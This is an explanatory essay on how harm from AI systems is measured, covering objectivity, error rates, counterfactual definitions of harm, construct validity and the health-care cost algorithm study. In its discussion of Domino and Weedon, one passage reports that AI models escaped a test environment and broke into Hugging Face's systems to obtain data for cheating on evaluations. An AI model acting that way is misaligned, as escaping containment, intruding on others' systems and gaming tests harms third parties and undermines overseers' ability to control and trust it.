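# Measuring harm from AI systems: what objective metrics capture and what they leave out

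## What it means to measure harm objectively

Measuring harm from AI systems means using counts, rates and scores to find out whether a system hurts people, whom it hurts and how badly. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, usually judged against how that person would otherwise have fared. Companies try to measure it before they release a system, and regulators and courts try after someone complains. Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert observe in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature* (2024) that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its AI Act both approach the problems of AI through the concepts of risk, harm and damage.

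Researchers disagree about how far harm can be measured objectively. Some hold that a claim of harm cannot be tested unless the harm can be measured. Others reply that every measurement of harm involves moral decisions, and that people who see only the final number have no chance to dispute those decisions.

### Two kinds of system

Most of the argument concerns predictors, which score people, and language models, which answer them.

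The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the examples of a bank that may use a predictor to decide who gets a loan and a state that may use one to help decide which prisoners to release on parole. The predictor learns from records of past cases and returns either a yes or no, or a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance that someone under arrest will commit another crime. COMPAS, which many US states and localities use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, is the most disputed example.

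Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write text in reply to what a user types. The harm may lie in the text itself, as with an insult, or in what a reader does with it, as with instructions for a weapon.

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. Metrics are easier to find for predictors than for chatbots. A parole predictor's forecast can eventually be checked against police files, where the person either appears again or does not. Engineers call this recorded outcome the label. The model learns to predict it, and testers score the model against it. A chatbot's answer usually has no label until a person or a second language model reads it and decides whether it was harmful.

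### Three senses of "objective"

Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of "objectivity" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* and argues that none reduces to another. Three senses matter most for measuring harm, including one that Douglas deliberately leaves off the list.

One sense of "objective" is *true whatever anyone thinks*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates it with the weather in Durham, in northern England. A local may find the day really hot and a Mexican may find it very cold, but both will accept that it was 21°C. People infer temperature from the length of a column of fluid, assuming that the length varies with temperature in a particular way. Early thermometers filled with mercury, air and water disagreed between the freezing and boiling points. According to Hasok Chang, scientists settled on air thermometers because they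 agreed best with one another. That gave scientists a reliable instrument but didn't prove that it tracked the real temperature.

Temperature is a construct, an idea that people cannot observe directly and must infer from something they can. The height of the liquid in a thermometer is a proxy, the quantity they observe instead. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what its users say it measures. Harm is also a construct, but it is harder to measure than temperature because it has no agreed reference point, such as the freezing point of water.

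Douglas omits this sense because no one can step outside human knowledge to check it. People can instead check whether several independent methods arrive at the same result, though those methods may still share a source of error.

A result can also be objective because it is *rule-bound*, meaning that anyone who follows the procedure gets the same answer without using personal judgement. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test. Any grader with the answer key will give the same mark, though someone first has to decide which answers are correct.

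Lastly, "objective" can mean *free of values*. Douglas separates this from a much weaker requirement that hardly anyone disputes, that people should not substitute their wishes for evidence. The word "harm" is hard to reconcile with freedom from values, because calling something a harm both describes and condemns it. Philosophers call such terms "thick", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "dangerous technology" as another example.

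A computation that follows fixed rules can still depend on value judgements. Whoever wrote the rule chose which inputs count and where the cut-off falls, and everyone who applies the rule applies those choices too. Douglas writes that a rigid procedure removes individual judgement but "in no way eliminates values". For example, the Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic rather than a matter of political bargaining. This removed the politicians' discretion, but the index relies on the contested ethical claim that if a consumer prefers one bundle of goods to another, that bundle is better for her.

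### Why institutions prefer rules

Rules carry values too, but officials still favour them. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that they do so because they are under suspicion. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) sums up the argument that professions with secure standing can rely on their members' judgement, while weak or politically exposed ones fall back on calculation. For example, wise officials who were free to tell each citizen what tax to pay might do a better job than the tax code, but citizens would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

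Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. The Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the two agencies' methods of cost-benefit analysis gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open conflict lasted more than a decade. Afterwards the government pushed for uniform methods and brought in academic economists to apply them.

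Both agencies had done calculations, but they disagreed on which benefits to count and how. Following either method more carefully would not have settled the disagreement.

### Right and wrong predictions

Most metrics for predictors are calculated from a table with four cells, which count predictions by whether the system predicted the outcome and whether it occurred. For example, if 20 of 1,000 people will develop a serious illness in the coming year, the base rate, or the share of the group that has the outcome, is 2%. System A answers "no" for everyone. System B flags 60 people, 15 of whom fall ill.

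| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and the system flags them (true positives) | 0 | 15 |
| Ill, and the system misses them (false negatives) | 20 | 5 |
| Well, but the system flags them (false positives) | 0 | 45 |
| Well, and the system clears them (true negatives) | 980 | 935 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| False negative rate | 100% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 4.6% |

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that match the labels. System A gets 980 of 1,000 right but finds none of the people it is meant to find. In its machine learning course, Google calls such a model useless and advises against relying on accuracy when one outcome is rare, though it notes that accuracy is often the default metric.

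The two error rates are calculated separately for people who are ill and people who are well. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag, which is 20 out of 20 for A and 5 out of 20 for B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, which is 45 out of 980 for B.

Many predictors return only a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a system or an official acts. Scores are calibrated when, among people with the same score, the share who have the outcome equals that score. Suppose B gives its 60 flagged people a score of 0.25 and the other 940 a score of about 0.005. B is calibrated, because 15 of the 60 fall ill, as do 5 of the 940, or about half a percent. The 45 false alarms do not count against B on this test, because a score of 0.25 means that about three quarters of the people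 who receive it should stay well. A system that gave all 1,000 people a score of 0.02 would also be calibrated, since 20 of them fall ill, but it would not help find the sick.

To minimize errors, a classifier should flag a person only when the chance of the outcome is above one half, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Nobody in the example has a chance near one half, so tuning B for maximum accuracy would make it flag no one, just like A.

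The result can change if the two kinds of error don't count equally. Let a missed illness be *c* times as bad as a false alarm, and count each false alarm as one unit of harm. System A's total harm is then 20*c*, from its 20 misses, and System B's is 5*c* + 45, from its 5 misses and 45 false alarms. B is the better system whenever *c* is greater than 3. This calculation is rule-bound, since anyone who uses the same *c* will get the same answer. But the records of the 1,000 people don't determine the value of *c*. A patient and an insurer could reasonably pick different values and therefore choose different systems.

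### The two positions

People who favour measurement argue that without it, nobody can settle the matter when one side says a system treats people badly and the company denies it. Plenty of people had complained about criminal-risk tools before the news site ProPublica investigated one of them, COMPAS, in 2016. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has become a critic of how his field uses numbers, concedes in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* (2022) that the investigation had an impact because it put a number on discrimination. A metric is also needed to tell whether a new version of a system does less damage than the old one, or than the human official it replaces. Enforcement is harder without metrics too. Porter notes that drug regulators needed objective tools because outsiders could hardly tell discretion from arbitrariness.

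Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. With the right legal requirements, they say, investigators can examine the whole decision process, and the need to specify everything makes trade-offs between values visible. They acknowledge that these benefits do not come automatically.

Critics of objective measurement object to the assumption that measuring a harm settles the ethical questions about it, not to the use of numbers. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that what experts present as objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. As an example, they cite OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,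 to get data for cheating on evaluations. The first accounts focused on out-of-control AI. An independent investigation put governance outside its scope, yet it still described several human design decisions that had contributed. Domino and Weedon say that treating risk as a property of the model leaves the problem to the laboratories and their technical evaluators and sidelines questions of rights and accountability.

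Researchers also make choices before they start counting harms. Quantitative researchers almost always assume that there is no discrimination and require the person alleging it to prove otherwise. Narayanan points out that this assumption is not a scientific requirement, and that researchers could just as well presume discrimination when they see a large disparity and require proof from those who doubt it. The same issue arises in deciding when to regulate. Cocito and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, who said in 2023 that "we shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm". Under that policy, some people must be harmed to provide the evidence for regulation. Cocito and colleagues also raise a concern based on the philosopher John Dewey's view that a problem begins as a feeling that something is off, well before anyone can classify it. An investigator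 who starts with a fixed list of harms may discard complaints that don't fit the list.

Defenders of measurement can reply that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to decide which hypotheses to accept. Richard Jeffrey argued this in 1956, in answer to Richard Rudner's claim that scientists must weigh the seriousness of possible mistakes whenever they accept a hypothesis. For system B, the engineers would publish the scores and a public body would pick *c*. That seems right for choosing *c*, but it doesn't settle how to assign the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case that Douglas studied, in which researchers tested whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed over which tissue samples were cancerous. They had to classify the doubtful samples before anyone could report a probability, and their choices affected how dangerous dioxin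 would look and therefore how well the public would be protected.

Both camps accept that choices go into the number. Kleinberg and colleagues count the exposure of those choices as a benefit, and Douglas allows that setting up a formal procedure may make its values easier to see. They disagree about whether people will keep questioning those choices once the number is in use. Porter's history has evidence for both views. Utilities and railroads challenged the Corps of Engineers at congressional hearings and made it explain its sampling and its assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but their questions helped force the Corps to spell out its methods. The opposite happened in American accounting. Some of the profession's leaders argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead and need an expert's interpretation, but regulators insisted on standard categories, and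 legal accounts can still mislead investors. Publishing a number does seem to open a decision to challenge when somebody has the means and the motive, but people with bad risk scores rarely have the resources that the railroads had.

### The steps of an assessment

Anyone who sets out to measure the harm a system does has a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Define harm precisely enough to compute it.
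2. Choose what to count as evidence of it.
3. Decide how much accuracy should matter.
4. For a predictor, choose a fairness metric, which means deciding what should be equal between groups.
5. For a language model, score how harmful its answers are.
6. Put different kinds of harm on one scale, or conclude that they do not belong on one.
7. Check for wrongs that no metric records, a wrong being a violation of what someone is owed, whether or not it leaves them worse off.
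8. Use the numbers to approve, reject or regulate the system.

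## Defining harm so that it can be computed

Most attempts to define harm precisely enough to compute it begin with the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition.

The account does not specify which alternative to compare the actual outcome with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit the obstacle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, may need 10 seconds to take over after an alert. The software steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and the crash injures him. Compared with driving straight on, which would have injured Bob much more, the car helped him. But Bob says that with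 a warning he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt, and if that is the alternative, the car harmed him.

Two research teams have turned the idea into formulas, and they disagree about which comparison to make.

### Comparing with a default action

Richens and colleagues require whoever asks about harm to name a default action, such as giving no treatment. They then use a causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the others and on background factors such as a patient's genes. For any given patient, the equations determine what would happen under every action, including actions that nobody took. The harm that an action did is:

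h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that might have followed the default.

- a is the action someone took, x is the background that the action could not affect, such as medical history, and y is the outcome.
- ā is the default action, and Y(ā) is the outcome it would have led to.
- P is the probability that this outcome would have been y′, given everything that did happen.
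- U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are.
- The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so a chance that the default would have been worse cannot cancel a chance that it would have been better.

To estimate harm before acting, an analyst averages h over the outcomes that the action might produce.

The team's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

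Those percentages do not say which patients would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues fill the gap by assuming three traits that occur independently of one another. Half of patients can survive the disease unaided, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. Among 100 typical patients, this gives six groups:

| Patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
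|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | live | live | live |
| 10 | live | live | die |
| 24 | die | live | live |
| 6 | die | live | die |
| 16 | die | die | live |
| 4 | die | die | die |

Let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who die on the treatment but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 has no such patients, while Treatment 2 has ten, or 10%.

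Benefit has the same formula as harm, with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility from choosing an action over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Suppose Treatment 1 saves 30 patients who would have died and harms none, while Treatment 2 saves 40 and harms 10. Both have a net benefit of 30 patients, so a system that maximizes expected utility ranks them equally.

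Both teams take it that doctors would prefer Treatment 1. To reproduce that preference, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm:

V = U − λh

The number λ measures the decision-maker's aversion to harm. When λ is 0, only expected utility counts. When λ is 1, it takes two units of benefit to offset one unit of harm, and Treatment 1 scores 0.8 while Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The penalty can change real decisions. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to pooled trial data. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when λ was 0 and 17.3 mg when λ was 100. Some doses below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

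They also prove a result about machine learning. Engineers usually train a system to maximize a score that depends only on what it did and what happened next. If outcomes matter enough to the user, then for any such score there is some change in circumstances after which the highest-scoring choice does more expected harm than an alternative that is at least as useful. This holds even if engineers retrain the system. The proof assumes the team's own definition of harm, so it gives no reason for concern to anyone who rejects that definition.

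### Comparing with every alternative

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2023), a conference paper with an expanded 2026 version, offer a rival definition. Their default is a level of utility, d, that the person could reasonably expect, and they consider every action that the agent could have taken. For each alternative, the harm is:

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

Here o is the actual outcome, o′ is the outcome under the alternative, and u is the utility of an outcome. The alternative counts only if the choice of action caused the difference in outcome. The action's harm is the largest value given by any alternative that counts.

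A restaurant tip shows what the "min" is for. Alice's bill is $100 and a 20% tip is customary, so the default is $20. If she has $5 and tips all of it, she does not harm the waiter, because she could not have given him more. If she tips $1 of the $5, the harm is $4. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, even though the waiter would have preferred $30.

The ordinary test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened without the action. It fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Most people would say that the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway. The definition instead uses a test called actual causation, which lets an investigator hold some of the actual facts fixed while changing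 the action. Here, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees. Without the bombing, the refugees would then live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

Beckers and colleagues apply this to the two treatments, with being cured as the default, and find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%.

Most of the change from 0% and 10% comes from considering every alternative. Of the 20 patients who die on Treatment 1, Treatment 2 would have saved 16. Of the 20 who die on Treatment 2, ten would have lived with no treatment, and Treatment 1 would have saved 16, including those ten. At this point the treatments are tied at 16%.

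The test of causation distinguishes the two treatments. Four patients in every hundred die whatever the doctor does. On Treatment 1 they die of the disease, which the treatment did not affect, so the treatment did not cause their deaths. On Treatment 2 the drug kills them before the disease can. As with the drone, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them. They would then have lived without the drug, so the drug caused their deaths, and the test adds four victims to Treatment 2's count.

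| Comparison | Test of causation | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment only | But-for | 0% | 10% |
| Every alternative | But-for | 16% | 16% |
| Every alternative | Actual causation | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 2 is more harmful under both definitions, but for different reasons. The 10% are people killed by the drug who would otherwise have survived the disease. The gap between 16% and 20% is made up entirely of people whom nobody could have saved.

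Each team thinks the other's definition gives absurd results. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. A doctor who only wanted to minimize harm would then leave patients untreated rather than give them Treatment 2, which saves 30 more in every hundred. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and that any action does zero harm compared with itself. Under their full rule, which also counts utility, the doctor in this example would choose Treatment 2 over no treatment as long as λ is below 3. At λ = 100, one of the values they used for aripiprazole, a doctor whose only available drug was Treatment 2 would withhold it, and half of patients would die. The objection therefore counts against large values of λ but not against the definition itself.

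Richens and colleagues object in turn that doctors usually call a drug less effective, rather than harmful, when another drug would have worked better. They also give a case in which actual causation seems to blame the wrong person. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The rival definition allows an investigator to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, although no rescue could really have worked.

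The formula from Richens and colleagues can also handle cases like the drone, but its user must choose which chains of cause and effect to count. The rival definition determines this automatically, but as a result it mishandles the case of the drowning soldier.

### What trial data can show

The figures of 0% and 10% depend on the assumed traits. A randomized trial would not reveal these figures, because each patient gets either the treatment or the alternative, and nobody observes what the other option would have done.

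Suppose a large trial finds that 80% of treated patients live, compared with 50% of untreated patients. We can't tell from these results how many patients the treatment harmed. The 20% who died on the treatment might all have died without it too, in which case it harmed nobody. But since half of patients survive untreated, the treatment might have harmed as many as 20% of patients, if everyone who died on it would otherwise have lived.

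Dawid and Senn (2023) give the general limits in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. The share harmed is at least the untreated survival rate minus the treated survival rate, or zero if that difference is negative. It is at most the untreated survival rate or the treated death rate, whichever is smaller. Here the survival rate is 50% without treatment and 80% with it, so the share harmed is between 0% and 20%.

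Treatments 1 and 2 would produce identical trial results, so the range is 0% to 20% for both. Their scores differ only because the example assumes they work differently. Treatment 1 scores 0% because it is assumed never to make anyone worse. Treatment 2 scores 10% because the allergy is assumed to be equally common among people who would have survived without treatment and people who would not. If every allergic patient would have survived untreated, it would harm 20%, and if none would have, it would harm nobody. The figures for aripiprazole have the same weakness. They come from a model of how one patient would respond to different doses, and a trial that gives each patient a single dose cannot check that model.

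The problem also affects AI systems that advise people. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers, such as diagnoses, and require the expert to choose from it. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. The authors assume that an expert who can find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still includes it. The harm can then be calculated as the share of cases in which the unaided expert is right and the shortlist leaves out the right answer.

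Nobody can test that assumption, because it concerns the same expert seeing the same case for the first time under two conditions. Experiments can test a weaker version about average success rates, but it gives only a range for the harm. Using predictions from two studies of human participants, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A shortlist can increase the number of right answers overall and still cause some errors the expert would not have made alone.

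Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer cannot work out from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm the system's internal model predicts its decisions will cause, because different internal models can produce the same behaviour.

### Changing the default

Even with complete information about what would have happened, the choice of default can reverse the verdict on harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take medication or have surgery. Medication keeps the patient stable but does not cure the disease (utility 0.5). Surgery either cures the patient fully (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). If the risk of death is 10%, the expected utility is 0.5 for medication and 0.9 for surgery.

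Suppose the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, so that the default is 1. Medication always falls short by 0.5, so its expected harm is 0.5. Surgery does less expected harm, 0.1, because it falls short by 1 but only in a tenth of cases.

Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for years and is used to it, so the default is 0.5. Medication then does no harm, while surgery falls 0.5 short of the default in a tenth of cases, for an expected harm of 0.05.

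| Default | Harm from medication | Harm from surgery | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | Surgery |
| Stable on medication (0.5) | 0 | 0.05 | Medication |

These figures count the whole shortfall from the default as harm. The full formula also limits harm to what the alternative would have provided, which changes the top row to 0.45 and 0.05 but does not change the ranking. The drugs, risks and utilities are the same in both rows, and only the patient's expectations differ.

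The default action also has to be chosen. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require with a passer-by who does not treat the same patient. The doctor did harm because the natural default for a doctor is to give the required treatment. The passer-by did none, since their natural default is to do nothing, though leaving the patient may still have been wrong. In these cases, people's views about who owed what to whom determine the default, so the calculated harm depends on those views. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default, and compare it to the control group in a trial, which the researcher also has to pick.

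### The dispute in precision medicine

In precision medicine, doctors try to choose treatments for individuals rather than for the average patient. The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should consider how many people a drug would harm as well as how many it would save. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided".

The two sides argue over an example in which 49% of patients recover if everyone gets a drug and 21% recover if nobody does. Dawid and Senn say that doctors should give the drug because more people recover with it. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug harming between 0% and 21% of patients.

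Mueller and Pearl narrow the range by adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In the example, 70% of the men chose the drug and 30% declined it. Men who took it and recovered made up 49% of all the men, and men who declined it and recovered made up 21%.

In the trial, 49% of men recover when everyone gets the drug. All of them are men who would have chosen it, so the men who would have declined it never recover on it. When nobody gets the drug, 21% of men recover. All of them are men who would have declined it, so the men who would have chosen it never recover without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and harms 21%. The women have the same trial results but made different choices, and by the same reasoning the drug saves 28% of them and harms none.

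Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic but object to using it. The calculation is valid only if the people in the trial and the people in the records are alike, including in what they would have chosen, which they think is highly implausible in practice. Their main objection is ethical. Suppose doctors follow "first, do no harm" and give a drug only if it saves more than three times as many people as it harms. This drug saves 49% of the men and harms 21%, so doctors would withhold it, and recoveries among men would fall from 49% to 21%.

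Dawid and Senn chose the factor of three. With a factor of two, doctors would give the drug. Beckers and colleagues note that Mueller and Pearl never state an explicit rule, and that the rule their critics attribute to them is a special case of the harm penalty λ. If a doctor can find out which men would choose the drug, giving it only to them is better than following either side's rule, and 70% recover.

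Two other statisticians, Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, side with Dawid and Senn. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), they warn that when the outcome is death, policies that count counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. Mueller and Pearl reply with an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. In their *Rejoinder* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the comparison was uneven, because only the counterfactual analysis used the records of patients' choices. They prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two methods always agree on whether there is harm when both use the same information. The methods can still recommend different treatments if one gives harm extra weight.

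The two sides disagree about that extra weight. Richens and colleagues think that a death the doctor caused differs ethically from a death the disease caused. Anyone who agrees may accept some additional deaths from disease to avoid causing deaths by treatment. A health ministry that wants as many survivors as possible has no reason to do so.

With three or more treatments, counting the people harmed can also lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example about tuberculosis:

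- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection.
- On strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop an infection that resists strong drugs.
- On weak antibiotics, one sixth recover without side effects and the rest develop an infection that resists weak drugs.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment.

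The circle arises because the count gives small and large setbacks equal weight. Ranking treatments by expected utility avoids it, and the formula of Richens and colleagues does this when λ is 0, but someone has to supply the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud give two utility scales that rank the six possible outcomes, from death to full recovery, in the same order but rank the three treatments in opposite orders.

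### Whether to define harm at all

Some definitions may be too slow to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that their definition is intractable in the worst case, meaning that computing time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. A program may have to check every alternative action in combination with every set of facts it could hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues reply that most practical cases involve few variables with few possible values, and that the ordinary but-for test, which is much faster, is often enough. Richens and colleagues are not convinced, because even their simple aripiprazole model allows any dose and any degree of improvement, so a program could never list all the alternatives. The reply from Beckers and colleagues seems adequate for a court examining one accident, but not for a system that must estimate harm before each of its own decisions.

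The philosopher Ben Bradley would stop trying to define harm. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he argued that the comparative account faces counterexamples that seem to refute it and that no alternative has won wide acceptance. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-defined concepts. In medicine, that might mean following Dawid and Senn's rule, under which doctors would count recoveries without asking whether the drug or the disease caused a death.

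Beckers and colleagues note that lawmakers already rely on the word "harm." The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act classified systems as high-risk if they posed a high risk of harm, and people the Commission consulted asked it to define the term. Beckers and colleagues add that a machine needs a formula for harm, although people can get by with an informal sense of it.

A formula can also help people identify the source of a disagreement. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may both accept that the patient would probably have lived if a doctor had read the scan. The family says this settles the matter, while the hospital says that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair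 comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and they count it as a strength that their definition leaves the default open. A court would have to decide whether the patient was entitled to a doctor's reading or only to the policy that saves the most patients, and more scans or a better causal model would not help it do so.

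## Choosing what to count as evidence of harm

People who agree on a definition of harm still have to decide what to count. Hospital databases and company logs do not directly record setbacks to someone's interests, so investigators have to use a proxy, such as recorded injuries, arrests or complaints.

### From an idea to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the thing a system actually measures. One of their examples is software that US school districts use to rate teachers. Producing such a rating takes four steps:

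1. Define the construct. Here it is how much a teacher adds to students' academic progress.
2. Choose a proxy. The software uses changes in students' test scores.
3. Collect the data and fit a formula. The software assumes that a student's score is roughly the local average plus the effects of that student's current and past teachers.
4. Test whether the result measures the construct.

Measuring even a simple quantity can go wrong at the third step. The UK's Universal Credit system bases benefits on monthly income, which it calculated by adding up the wages paid into a claimant's account within a one-month window. A claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and would then receive less in benefits.

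At the fourth step, computer scientists usually check only whether a model predicts the labels correctly for new cases. Jacobs and Wallach recommend a wider set of tests from psychology, education and political science. The first row below is a test of reliability and the rest are tests of validity.

| Test | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the number stay the same when the construct has not changed? | A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
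| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Hardly anyone would believe that a veteran teacher improved that much in a year. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A fifth-grade teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. |
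| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up a different construct? | A hospital algorithm's estimates of medical need partly reflected patients' access to care. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and White patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded theories about the construct? | People of higher social status tend to be healthier, but a measure based on income alone gives wealthy students a low status despite their good health. |
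| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and some of the tests can mislead. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other risk tools that rely on arrests, because the tools all have the same fault. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova similarly complains that well-being researchers mostly check their questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. The last test in the table also requires an explicit value judgement about which consequences are bad.

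### When people disagree about the idea itself

The tests work best when everyone means the same thing by the construct. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict.

Jacobs and Wallach examine the argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica showed that it wrongly gave high-risk scores to Black defendants more often than to White defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that Black and White defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica was testing whether both groups suffer comparable errors, while Northpointe was testing whether a score means the same thing for everyone. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were arguing about values. They object to conducting that argument in mathematics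 because it hides the choice from the people the system affects most.

Harm seems to be contested in the same way. In the brain-scan case from Beckers and colleagues, the family and the hospital could agree on every fact and still disagree about the default. Validity tests can help people who share an idea of harm choose the best proxy for it, but they can't determine which idea people should adopt.

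### The health-care cost study

Many US hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals try to select the patients who would benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest medical need, and they buy software to predict who they will be. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

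Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the data used to calculate them, and the patients' later costs and medical records. For its program, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

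The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was in some ways a reasonable choice, because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers already have the bills, and the program was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

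The tool looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Costs were also close among patients with the highest scores, so the scores were well calibrated to cost for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses are an imperfect proxy too, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

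Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases could each reduce the care that Black patients receive. Because of this gap, even a model that predicted costs perfectly would, on average, rank Black patients below White patients who were just as sick.

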